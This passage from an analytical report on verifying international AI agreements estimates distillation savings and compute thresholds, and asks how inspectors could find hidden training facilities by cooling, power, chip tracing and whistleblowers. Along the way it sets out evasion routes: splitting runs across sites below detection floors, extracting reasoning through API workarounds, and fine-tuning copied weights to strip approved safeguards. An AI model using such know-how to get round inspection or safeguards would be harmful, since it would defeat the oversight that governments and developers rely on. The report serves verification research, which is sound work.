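Anthropic has a stake in that last point, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress that seems to show those restrictions failing depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how laboratories with little compute can also catch up by replicating other developers' innovations.

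In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that some Chinese laboratories are hacking or jailbreaking American APIs and that stopping them is important. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to how well Chinese companies do post-training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to have more than a negligible effect on its next model.

### What the outputs can replace

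A rough calculation shows which stage of training the alleged campaigns could have saved. Suppose the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, which makes 8 × 10¹⁰ tokens in all. Training a student with 50 billion active parameters on them takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹⁰) = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

If the same student first trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of general text, that stage took 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. Lambert assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which total 150 to 400 billion tokens.

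| Training stage | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 5,000 H100s at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, on general text | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 26 days |
| Teacher's outputs, 5,000 tokens per exchange | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.3 hours |
| Teacher's outputs, 25,000 tokens per exchange | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 17 hours |

Even with the longer exchanges, training on the outputs adds less than 3% to the compute for the first stage, and that assumes one student receives all the outputs that Anthropic attributed to three companies. The outputs are also far too few to replace the general text. A laboratory would need three billion exchanges of 5,000 tokens, nearly 190 times the alleged number, to supply that much text. A student like this one therefore still needs the large training run that inspectors are looking for.

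The computation used to generate the teacher's outputs is also a small part of what the student gains. A project that wrote 80 billion tokens with its own 50-billion-parameter model would use about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If it kept only one answer in ten, it would use 8 × 10²² FLOP, under 2% of the first stage. Generating text leaves chips partly idle, so the share of chip time would be higher, but still modest. Quality is the harder problem, because a weaker model writes worse answers, and the project would have to improve them with reinforcement learning, human experts or a lot of trial and error.

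The saving is therefore mostly in post-training and the research leading up to it. Lambert says the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to matter there. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable.

Reinforcement learning limits how much of post-training a teacher model's outputs can replace. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distilled data is mainly useful for preparing the student for reinforcement learning, which then produces the major gains in capability. Lambert points out that during reinforcement learning the student has to generate its own attempts rather than use another model's. Generating them takes most of the compute at that stage, though good preparation may still shorten it.

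This limits how much compute distillation can save in the final run. If reinforcement learning took half of the run's compute, distillation would save less than half of the total, because it can't replace reinforcement learning completely.

Distillation could save more on the work around the final run, such as producing synthetic data and testing ideas that fail. A project with a good teacher gets finished data and can skip some of the tests, but not all. Lambert says researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse, so working out which outputs help is a research problem.

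Inspectors should therefore account for distillation by reducing the tenfold allowance of chip time for a project without its own efficient recipe. The compute figure for the final run needs little or no reduction when the student model learns only from text.

### Whether the project can reach a teacher

Distillation also depends on access, which companies have begun to restrict. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that, because of new safeguards, distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of Claude's reasoning tokens, the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes this more broadly, as a cut of about 90% to 99% in the data harvested from Claude.

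Anthropic considers Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of text for training another model, according to a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company limits how reasoning can move between accounts, blocks requests that appear designed to extract it, and bans or restricts persistent offenders. Anthropic adds on a help page that it encrypts Claude's reasoning and has closed a loophole that let some users recover it.

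If all extraction fell by as much as Anthropic claims, the 80 billion tokens in the example would shrink to between 0.8 and 8 billion, well below the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, and its figure doesn't cover ordinary answers or other companies' models. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), laboratories can also buy records of conversations that legitimate customers had with American models. Defences aimed at a laboratory's own requests don't stop that.

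The attempted extraction may also have grown well beyond the February figures. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has blocked trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Not all of that traffic would have become training data, but even if three trillion tokens had, training the 50-billion-parameter student on them would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the first stage's compute.

Keeping a model off the market seems to prevent distillation better than policing its customers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. A declared model that its owner never sells would leave a rival with few outputs to train on. Inspection gives the other side some outputs, because its inspectors see the answers to their tests, but the parties can limit and log those queries, and a few thousand test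 questions would produce far less training data than 16 million exchanges.

A project that can't access the declared model may still be able to train on another model's outputs. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert notes that strong open-weight models reduce the need for Claude or GPT as teachers, and suggests that open models may be easier to distil from. Because their weights are public, a project can also use their full output probabilities without permission. Open models help most until the project's own model reaches the level of the best one. If the best open model already matches the declared model, the project doesn't need to train anything.

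### Counting the saving once

The starting figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP comes from models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, all of which the American agencies accuse of distilling. If the accusations are right, the figure already reflects any compute that distillation saved. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is common practice throughout the industry, which changes little here. An inspector who subtracts from the starting figure to account for distillation is probably counting the same saving twice.

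The annual rates have the same problem. Some of the low-compute models used to estimate them were trained on the outputs of stronger models, so part of the measured fall in compute comes from improvements in those stronger models.

With required compute falling 10x a year, an unnecessary factor of two makes a matching run seem to fit inside a given facility more than three months too early, and an unnecessary factor of ten makes it seem to fit a full year too early.

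A separate adjustment makes sense only where the hidden project's position differs from that of the companies behind the starting figure:

- If inspectors know only the declared model's own compute, and its developer trained it without a stronger teacher, a distilling rival could need less. Inspectors should reduce the figure in that case.
- If the project has a strong teacher's weights, it can use full probabilities in the first stage of training. The accused companies couldn't get these through American APIs. Nobody has published a reliable saving for models of this size, so inspectors should treat it as a reason to plan around the fast case rather than invent a factor.
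- If the project can't reach any comparable teacher, the starting figure may be too low. The correction to the final run is probably small, but the project would need more time and chips to develop its data.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories, and would hurt the independent ones more than the large technology companies. Anthropic's safeguards may test this prediction. If they hold, and the accused companies start to need clearly more compute for a given capability than past trends suggest, that would suggest distillation accounted for much of their efficiency. If their compute needs stay on trend, Lambert's doubts will look stronger. Neither result would be decisive, because the companies can switch to open-weight teachers or reuse data they have already collected.

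### When the owner copies the model

A party that owns the declared model can use much less compute than distillation needs by copying the weights, which takes no training compute, and fine-tuning the copy. Fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active parameters on 80 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, as in the example above. At 40% of rated speed, 23 H100s could do that in 30 days. Inspectors who can reliably find only clusters of thousands of chips would have little chance of noticing one that small.

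With fine-tuning on that scale, the owner could remove safeguards that inspectors had approved in the declared model, or train the copy further in a field that the agreement restricts. If the agreement caps capabilities, the copy starts at the cap, and the owner could push it past the cap with more reinforcement learning unless the parties also limit post-training.

An owner with few undeclared chips might still choose to distil the declared model. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions that take less compute to run, and a smaller model would let a hidden site run more copies at once. Training it would take more compute than copying the declared model's weights and could be easier to detect.

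Current rules offer little protection against this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get round a compute threshold.

The estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore useful mainly when a party can't copy what it wants. It can't if it is trying to match another party's stronger model, or if the agreement keeps the declared model's weights where neither side can remove them alone. Without such control over the weights, a search for large training runs reveals little about the declared model's owner, because the only large run it needed was the declared one.

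## Turning compute into a facility that inspectors could find

A party that can't copy the declared model has to train its own model to match it, which requires a building with chips, power and cooling. Inspectors can estimate the size of that building from the training compute. The best public evidence suggests that they could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) or more, as long as nobody is hiding them. The run that brought DeepSeek-V3.2 to roughly Grok 4's level used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would fit in a much smaller facility.

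### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = training compute / (chip speed × utilisation × seconds).

An H100 capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, so 10,000 of them do 3.5 × 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility that size draws about 10 MW. Other estimates are a little higher. Scher and Thiergart give about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the rule of thumb that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which gives about 14 MW for 10,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each.

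| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 30 days | H100s for 100 days | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough scale of OpenAI's released models in 2025 | 10²⁷ | 965,000 | 289,000 | 79,000 |
| Grok 4 itself | 5 × 10²⁶ | 482,000 | 145,000 | 40,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, near Grok 4's level | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4,050 | 1,220 | 330 |

The table covers final runs only. A party that had to develop its own recipe might need ten times the chip time, or about 3,300 H100s running for a year to reach Grok 4's level.

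Utilisation and number format can each change these counts by about a factor of two. A run at 20% utilisation, which is common in reinforcement learning, needs twice as many chips. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers assumed here needs fewer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about double its 16-bit speed.

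A project can also get by with fewer chips if it runs them for longer, but only up to a point, because methods improve in the meantime. Suppose a run would take T years if it started today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year. A project that waits w years before starting will finish after

w + T × r^(−w) years.

This total is smallest when the run takes 1/ln r years. If efficiency improves 10x a year, that is 0.43 years, or about five months. It is about three months at 50x a year and eleven months at 3x. A project facing a longer run would finish sooner if it waited for better methods. A project that doubted it would get those methods might still start at once, so inspectors can't dismiss year-long runs. But a run of between 100 days and five months is a sensible assumption, and DeepSeek-V3.2's run would need about 770 H100s to finish in five months.

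Newer chips shrink the building further. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6x each year. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, and the H100 less than a tenth. The H100 is now more useful as a unit of compute than as a guide to what a new data centre contains.

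Plans for a Google data centre in Nebraska fit that rate. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW before cooling, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. 10 MW of computing equipment holds 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 23,000 at the second.

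If inspectors find facilities by their heat and power, the detection floor stays fixed in megawatts, but the compute that fits beneath it grows by about 1.6x a year as chips become more energy-efficient. A hidden project would benefit only if it could get new chips. If the agreement tracks chips from the factory, the project may have to use older ones.

### Running the finished model

After training, one copy of the model needs very little hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the weights. Two standard servers with eight chips each would have some memory left over. Those servers draw less than 20 kW.

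How much work a small cluster can do depends on the model. Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters, so generating one token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, and the chips run at 10% of their rated speed because generating text leaves them partly idle. Each H100 then generates 1,000 tokens a second. If an AI agent working without a break generates 50 tokens a second, 16 chips can run 320 agents. A million agents would need 50,000 chips and at least 50 MW of power. These figures leave out the compute needed to read input, which can be substantial when agents work through long documents.

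Figures from Epoch AI imply that OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve around a billion people at the end of 2025, or roughly one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. At that ratio, a government would need about 87,000 to provide the same service to 100 million people, and they would draw nearly 100 MW.

Inspectors who missed the training run could therefore still find the hidden system if its owner ran it at that scale, but they would have little chance of finding a few hundred agents working on selected tasks, such as weapons research or breaking into networks. Baker and colleagues, who deal only with large-scale computing, acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far cheaper for governments than policing every small cluster that could run one.

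### Cooling and power as evidence

*Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware there. But inspectors can only install equipment in data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands and finding hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to become unworkable first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

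Their argument starts with cooling, the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
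| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but uses cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same sort of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning looks like the units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

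Power records can also help inspectors find a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company can easily see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of that size or more. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 100 kW facility could go unnoticed among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone. Power records work best alongside satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

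The counts in the table come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the middle row from the other two. The top row is a 70% confidence interval and probably an undercount, because the study missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. Even so, a large inspectorate could manage a list of 1,325 sites, but probably not one of 30,000. Most of the sites wouldn't contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI work in 2024.

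Koopmanschap and Barten report the most direct evidence for a floor near 10 MW, a test of an image classifier by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Nothing in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that the method always fails on small sites. And the perfect detection rate above 10 MW doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a nationwide search.

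### Tracing the chips

Inspectors can also start by tracing chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. It lists among these other owners dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

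A million chips would fill a hundred facilities of the size that satellites can probably find, so the limit is very loose. Inspectors also can't tell where chips are from the owner's name. Epoch has located facilities that hold only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, which also relied on public data, found more than 500 systems and estimated that these were 10–20% of the total. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of AI compute.

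Epoch AI bases its ownership figures mainly on analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures. These sources are good enough to show broad shares. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, from Epoch AI, reports that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But 10,000 chips are only about 0.05% of the world's stock, and these estimates can't detect a gap that small. The records may also be false if the owner works with the state under suspicion.

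Inspectors would do better with records of individual chips from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors only have to search for chips sold before the agreement.

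### Staff, intelligence and inspections

Baker and colleagues put more weight on people than on satellite images. Three of their six layers of verification are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and receive rewards for reporting a violation. Interviews might expose inconsistencies even if nobody meant to reveal anything. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, and they have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about nuclear violations.

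All of this depends on how many people know about the project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The lists probably omit people who could also report a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. If each person had an independent 1% chance of exposing the project, the chance of exposure would be 57% with 85 people and 94% with 287. Real chances would not be equal or independent, because a state would choose loyal people and watch them. Still, the number of people needed to train a model doesn't fall tenfold a year as the compute might, so human sources could remain useful after the building becomes too small to notice. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may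 eventually replace much of the engineering staff, though some people would probably still have to run the organisation and maintain its data centres.

Inspectors can check whether a suspicious building contains AI chips, but they first need a reason to visit it. Satellite images, public information and records from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment can provide one. Baker and colleagues class these methods, and inspections for hidden clusters, as supplements because a determined state could evade them. But evasion usually involves more contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

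### How much confidence to place in the floor

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that only one open study supports the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents. That study shows that inspectors can detect facilities of that size, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods, and a search that combined every source might do better than any single source.

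Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe the range as very uncertain.

Inspectors therefore need two working figures for the detection floor. For a facility whose owner makes no special effort to hide it, they can use 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. For a state determined to hide its work, the cautious figure is 100,000, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. The lower figure is better for planning searches, but the cautious one is the better test of whether the agreement is safe, because inspectors are looking for a state that has broken it on purpose.

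How much risk to accept between the two is a political decision. An essay in War on the Rocks compares it to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections a complete ban required. Each government chose its number based on how much uncertainty it would tolerate, not on a seismologist's estimate. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

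### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four set numerical thresholds. The strictest of the four is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

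| Proposal | Prohibits training above (FLOP) | H100s to reach that in 100 days | Licenses or monitors training above (FLOP) | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 290 for 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitors clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 10²⁵ | Prohibits above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licenses above 10¹⁷ |
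| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 10²⁵ | Prohibits above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licenses above 10¹⁸ |

Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than the combined rated speed of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would prohibit those faster than about 100,000. A cluster at the lower limit would need nearly eight years to do 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so Miotti and colleagues' hardware limit would stop a developer long before their training limit did.

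Inspectors could hope to find a secret facility large enough to break the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in 100 days. But a run that matched Grok 4 with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below that limit, and below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which two of the proposals start to license training. Both proposals would still require a licence for the hardware if the run took 100 days, because it would need 1,220 H100s, which exceed their licensing thresholds of 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Only the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would prohibit the run outright, but 290 H100s could reach that limit in 100 days, and inspectors can't expect to spot so few from outside. Satellites can probably find 10,000 H100s, which is more than 600 times the limit of 16, about the number needed to run one copy of a large open model. An agreement with thresholds that low has to rely on tracking chips and on human sources.

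### Training across many sites

The conversion from chips to a building assumes all the chips are in one place. Distributed training splits a run between sites that exchange updates over a network, and Google has already used several data centres to train its Gemini models. Companies do this openly to get more computing power than one site can supply. Because the detection floor applies to each site separately, a developer could combine the compute of several sites that each fall below it.

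Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split between 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing one facility with all 100,000, but each of the 20 would draw only about 6 MW. Splitting the run might cost more, but they think a state could afford it. They expect distributed training to become practical for such a state, though they are unsure how far the methods will develop.

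More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the sites share staff or suppliers, finding one could lead inspectors to the rest. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could still work when a run is spread over fairly small clusters.

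Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but that is more intrusive and costs more. Even the limit of 16 H100s may not be enough on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) praises the agreement that sets this limit but argues that its drafters did not deal adequately with the threat of illicit distributed training.

Distributed training matters most when the declared model is near the frontier and matching it would take hundreds of thousands of chips. A project that needs only 1,220 H100s for 100 days has little reason to split them across sites, because a single site of that size is much too small for satellites to find reliably.

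## Calculating when a hidden training run drops below detection

Inspectors can estimate when a matching run would fit in a facility they would probably miss. The calculation uses three estimates: the compute a matching system needs, how fast that amount falls, and the most compute a facility could supply without being found. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They say the urgency of better detection depends on how fast the required compute falls, but they don't estimate when the breaking point will arrive.

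### The basic formula

Let C be the training compute needed to match the declared model now, F the compute that a facility at the detection floor can do in one run, and g the efficiency rate. After t years, the matching run needs C × g^(−t) FLOP. It reaches the floor when that equals F, so g^t = C/F, and

t = ln(C/F) / ln g.

C/F is the margin. The time it lasts grows only with its logarithm. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, a tenfold margin lasts one year and a hundredfold margin lasts two.

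Suppose inspectors know only that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the detection floor is a facility with 10,000 H100s. That facility can do 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of rated speed, so Grok 4 took about 14.5 times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, it will take ln 14.5 / ln 10, or about 1.2, years for the compute needed to match Grok 4 to fall to what the facility can do in 100 days. The table gives the number of years for other rates of improvement and detection floors.

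| Efficiency rate per year | Floor of 100,000 H100s | Floor of 10,000 H100s | Floor of 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.5 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 3x | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 10x | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 20x | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 50x | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 60x | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.2 |

Anson Ho's 80% interval for the rate, 2x to 50x a year, gives a range of 0.7 to 3.9 years for the run to drop below the 10,000-chip floor. The count starts when C was correct, which here is Grok 4's release in July 2025. The central estimate is therefore September 2026, with an interval from March 2026 to May 2029.

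The left-hand column uses the cautious floor for a state determined to hide its work. The margin there is only 1.4, so it lasts about six months even at an efficiency gain of 2x a year.

### Newer chips and distillation

The basic formula keeps the floor fixed in FLOP, but better chips can raise it. If the compute available at the floor grows by a factor h each year, it is F × h^t after t years. Distillation works differently, because it reduces the requirement once, by a factor d. With both included,

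t = ln(C/(dF)) / (ln g + ln h).

The right value of h depends on how inspectors find facilities:

- If they look for heat and power, h is about 1.6, the yearly improvement in computation per watt.
- If they look for unexplained spending, h is about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.
- If a constant share of new chips escapes tracking, h could approach 2.5, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year.
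- If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow and h is 1.

With the 10,000-chip floor and g at 10x a year, an h of 1.6 shortens the time from 14 months to just under 12, and an h of 2.5 shortens it to 10. Better chips matter more when algorithms improve slowly. With g at 3x a year, an h of 1.6 shortens the time from 2.4 years to 1.7.

The best available figure for d is a guess by Ho in an April 2026 Epoch AI essay. He thinks distillation can narrow a compute gap several times over but probably not tenfold. One of his examples is a set of smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8%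 in science. An estimate of d based on mathematics alone would therefore be far too high for a system that has to match the declared model broadly. Ho also cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. He treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's share, because Olmo 3's training included other improvements.

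If d is 3, the 14 months fall to eight, and also setting h to 1.6 reduces them to seven. Setting d to 3 suits a C taken from Grok 4's own training. Inspectors who take C from one of the low-compute Chinese models should leave d at 1 to avoid counting the saving twice.

The same formula can also apply to a party that has to develop its own training recipe. If developing the recipe takes ten times the chip time of the final run, d is 0.1, which adds a year when efficiency improves 10x per year.

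### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from the central case, in which the margin lasts 1.2 years.

| Input | Range | Years until the run fits under the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rate | 2x to 50x a year | 3.9 to 0.7 |
| Compute needed now | 5 × 10²⁶ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 to already under |
| Detection floor | 1,000 to 100,000 H100s | 2.2 to 0.2 |
| Length of the run | 30 days to one year | 1.7 to 0.6 |
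| Saving from distillation | None to threefold | 1.2 to 0.7 |
| Growth of compute at the floor | None to 1.6x a year | 1.2 to 1.0 |

The efficiency rate has the widest range, but most of that range gives inspectors more time. A rate of 2x instead of 10x adds 2.7 years, while a rate of 50x removes only six months. The other two large uncertainties can remove more time. Inspectors lose a year if the state can hide 100,000 H100s, and they have no time left if they started from Grok 4's compute when they should have used DeepSeek-V3.2's.

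How much the rate matters also depends on the margin. Efficiency gains of 10x a year rather than 3x would bring a hidden run below detection more than two years sooner if the margin is 100, but only about two months sooner if it is 1.4. Inspectors with little margin left would gain more from checking C and F than from another study of algorithmic progress.

A year-long run would halve the time remaining before hidden training drops below detection, though a project has more reason to wait and do a shorter run later if algorithmic efficiency is improving quickly.

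### Starting from a lower compute figure

GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored higher than Grok 4. If C is set to that estimate, it is only 1.9 times the 10,000-chip floor. Algorithmic efficiency gains would erase that margin in seven months at 3x a year, three and a half months at 10x, and two months at 50x.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro offers a rough test of this forecast. It came out in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5, and scored within a third of a point of it. At 10x a year, the formula gives a requirement of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that date. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, which implies a rate of about 15x. But Epoch rates its estimate of GPT-5's compute as speculative. If GPT-5 took half as much compute, the rate would be about 6x, and if it took twice as much, 39x. The result fits a central rate of 10x but doesn't narrow the range much.

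DeepSeek-V3.2 used the least compute of any model near Grok 4's level, and its 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is already below the 10,000-chip floor. The margin is 0.12, so the formula gives minus 11 months at efficiency gains of 10x a year. The negative result means that runs this efficient fit under the floor from the start, not that anyone could have matched Grok 4 in January 2025, before it existed.

The figures below therefore show how long smaller floors would last, in years from December 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out. The fast case is again 20x a year, as in the other forecasts over several years.

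| Detection floor | 3x a year | 10x a year | 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 H100s | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 16 H100s | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| One H100 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

By early 2026, even a search that found every cluster of 1,000 H100s would no longer have been enough to detect a hidden training run. At the central rate, a search that found every cluster of 100 would be enough until about the start of 2027. The limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's proposed agreement would be enough until late 2027.

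The bottom row is close to an extreme case that Barnett describes, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at that point. The row is not a forecast of when that will happen, because Grok 4 isn't such a model and a consumer chip is slower than an H100. The row's date may also be too early for a model at Grok 4's level, because some of the best methods save less compute in very small runs.

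### When declared models keep improving

So far the target has stayed still. If the parties keep training better declared models, the verifier needs to estimate the hidden project's lag.

A hidden project benefits from both effects that Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets it match the old declared model with less compute, and the performance effect lets it train a more capable model at the detection floor.

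Ho and colleagues tried to measure the performance effect directly. Among models with similar training compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart. At the median rate, a project with a fixed stock of chips would go from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's in a little over two and a half years. The median is only a rough guide, because the full range of rates gives times from eight months to more than ten years.

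Owners of declared models benefit from the same effects and can also buy more chips. Pilz and colleagues first assume that every developer's budget stays constant, then drop the assumption because leading developers had raised their spending so quickly. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Such growth in spending widens the leaders' advantage even when everyone has the same methods.

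The lag follows from combining the two trends. Let s be the factor by which the training compute of the best declared models grows each year. If the newest one took C, the one released L years ago took C/s^L. Methods have improved for L years since then, so matching that older model now takes C/(s^L × g^L). A hidden project at the detection floor can match the model for which this equals F, so

L = ln(C/F) / (ln s + ln g).

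Epoch AI estimates s at 5, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. If C is 5 × 10²⁶, the floor is 10,000 H100s and g is 10, the lag is 0.68 years, or about eight months. Changing s to 4 or 6 changes the lag by less than a month.

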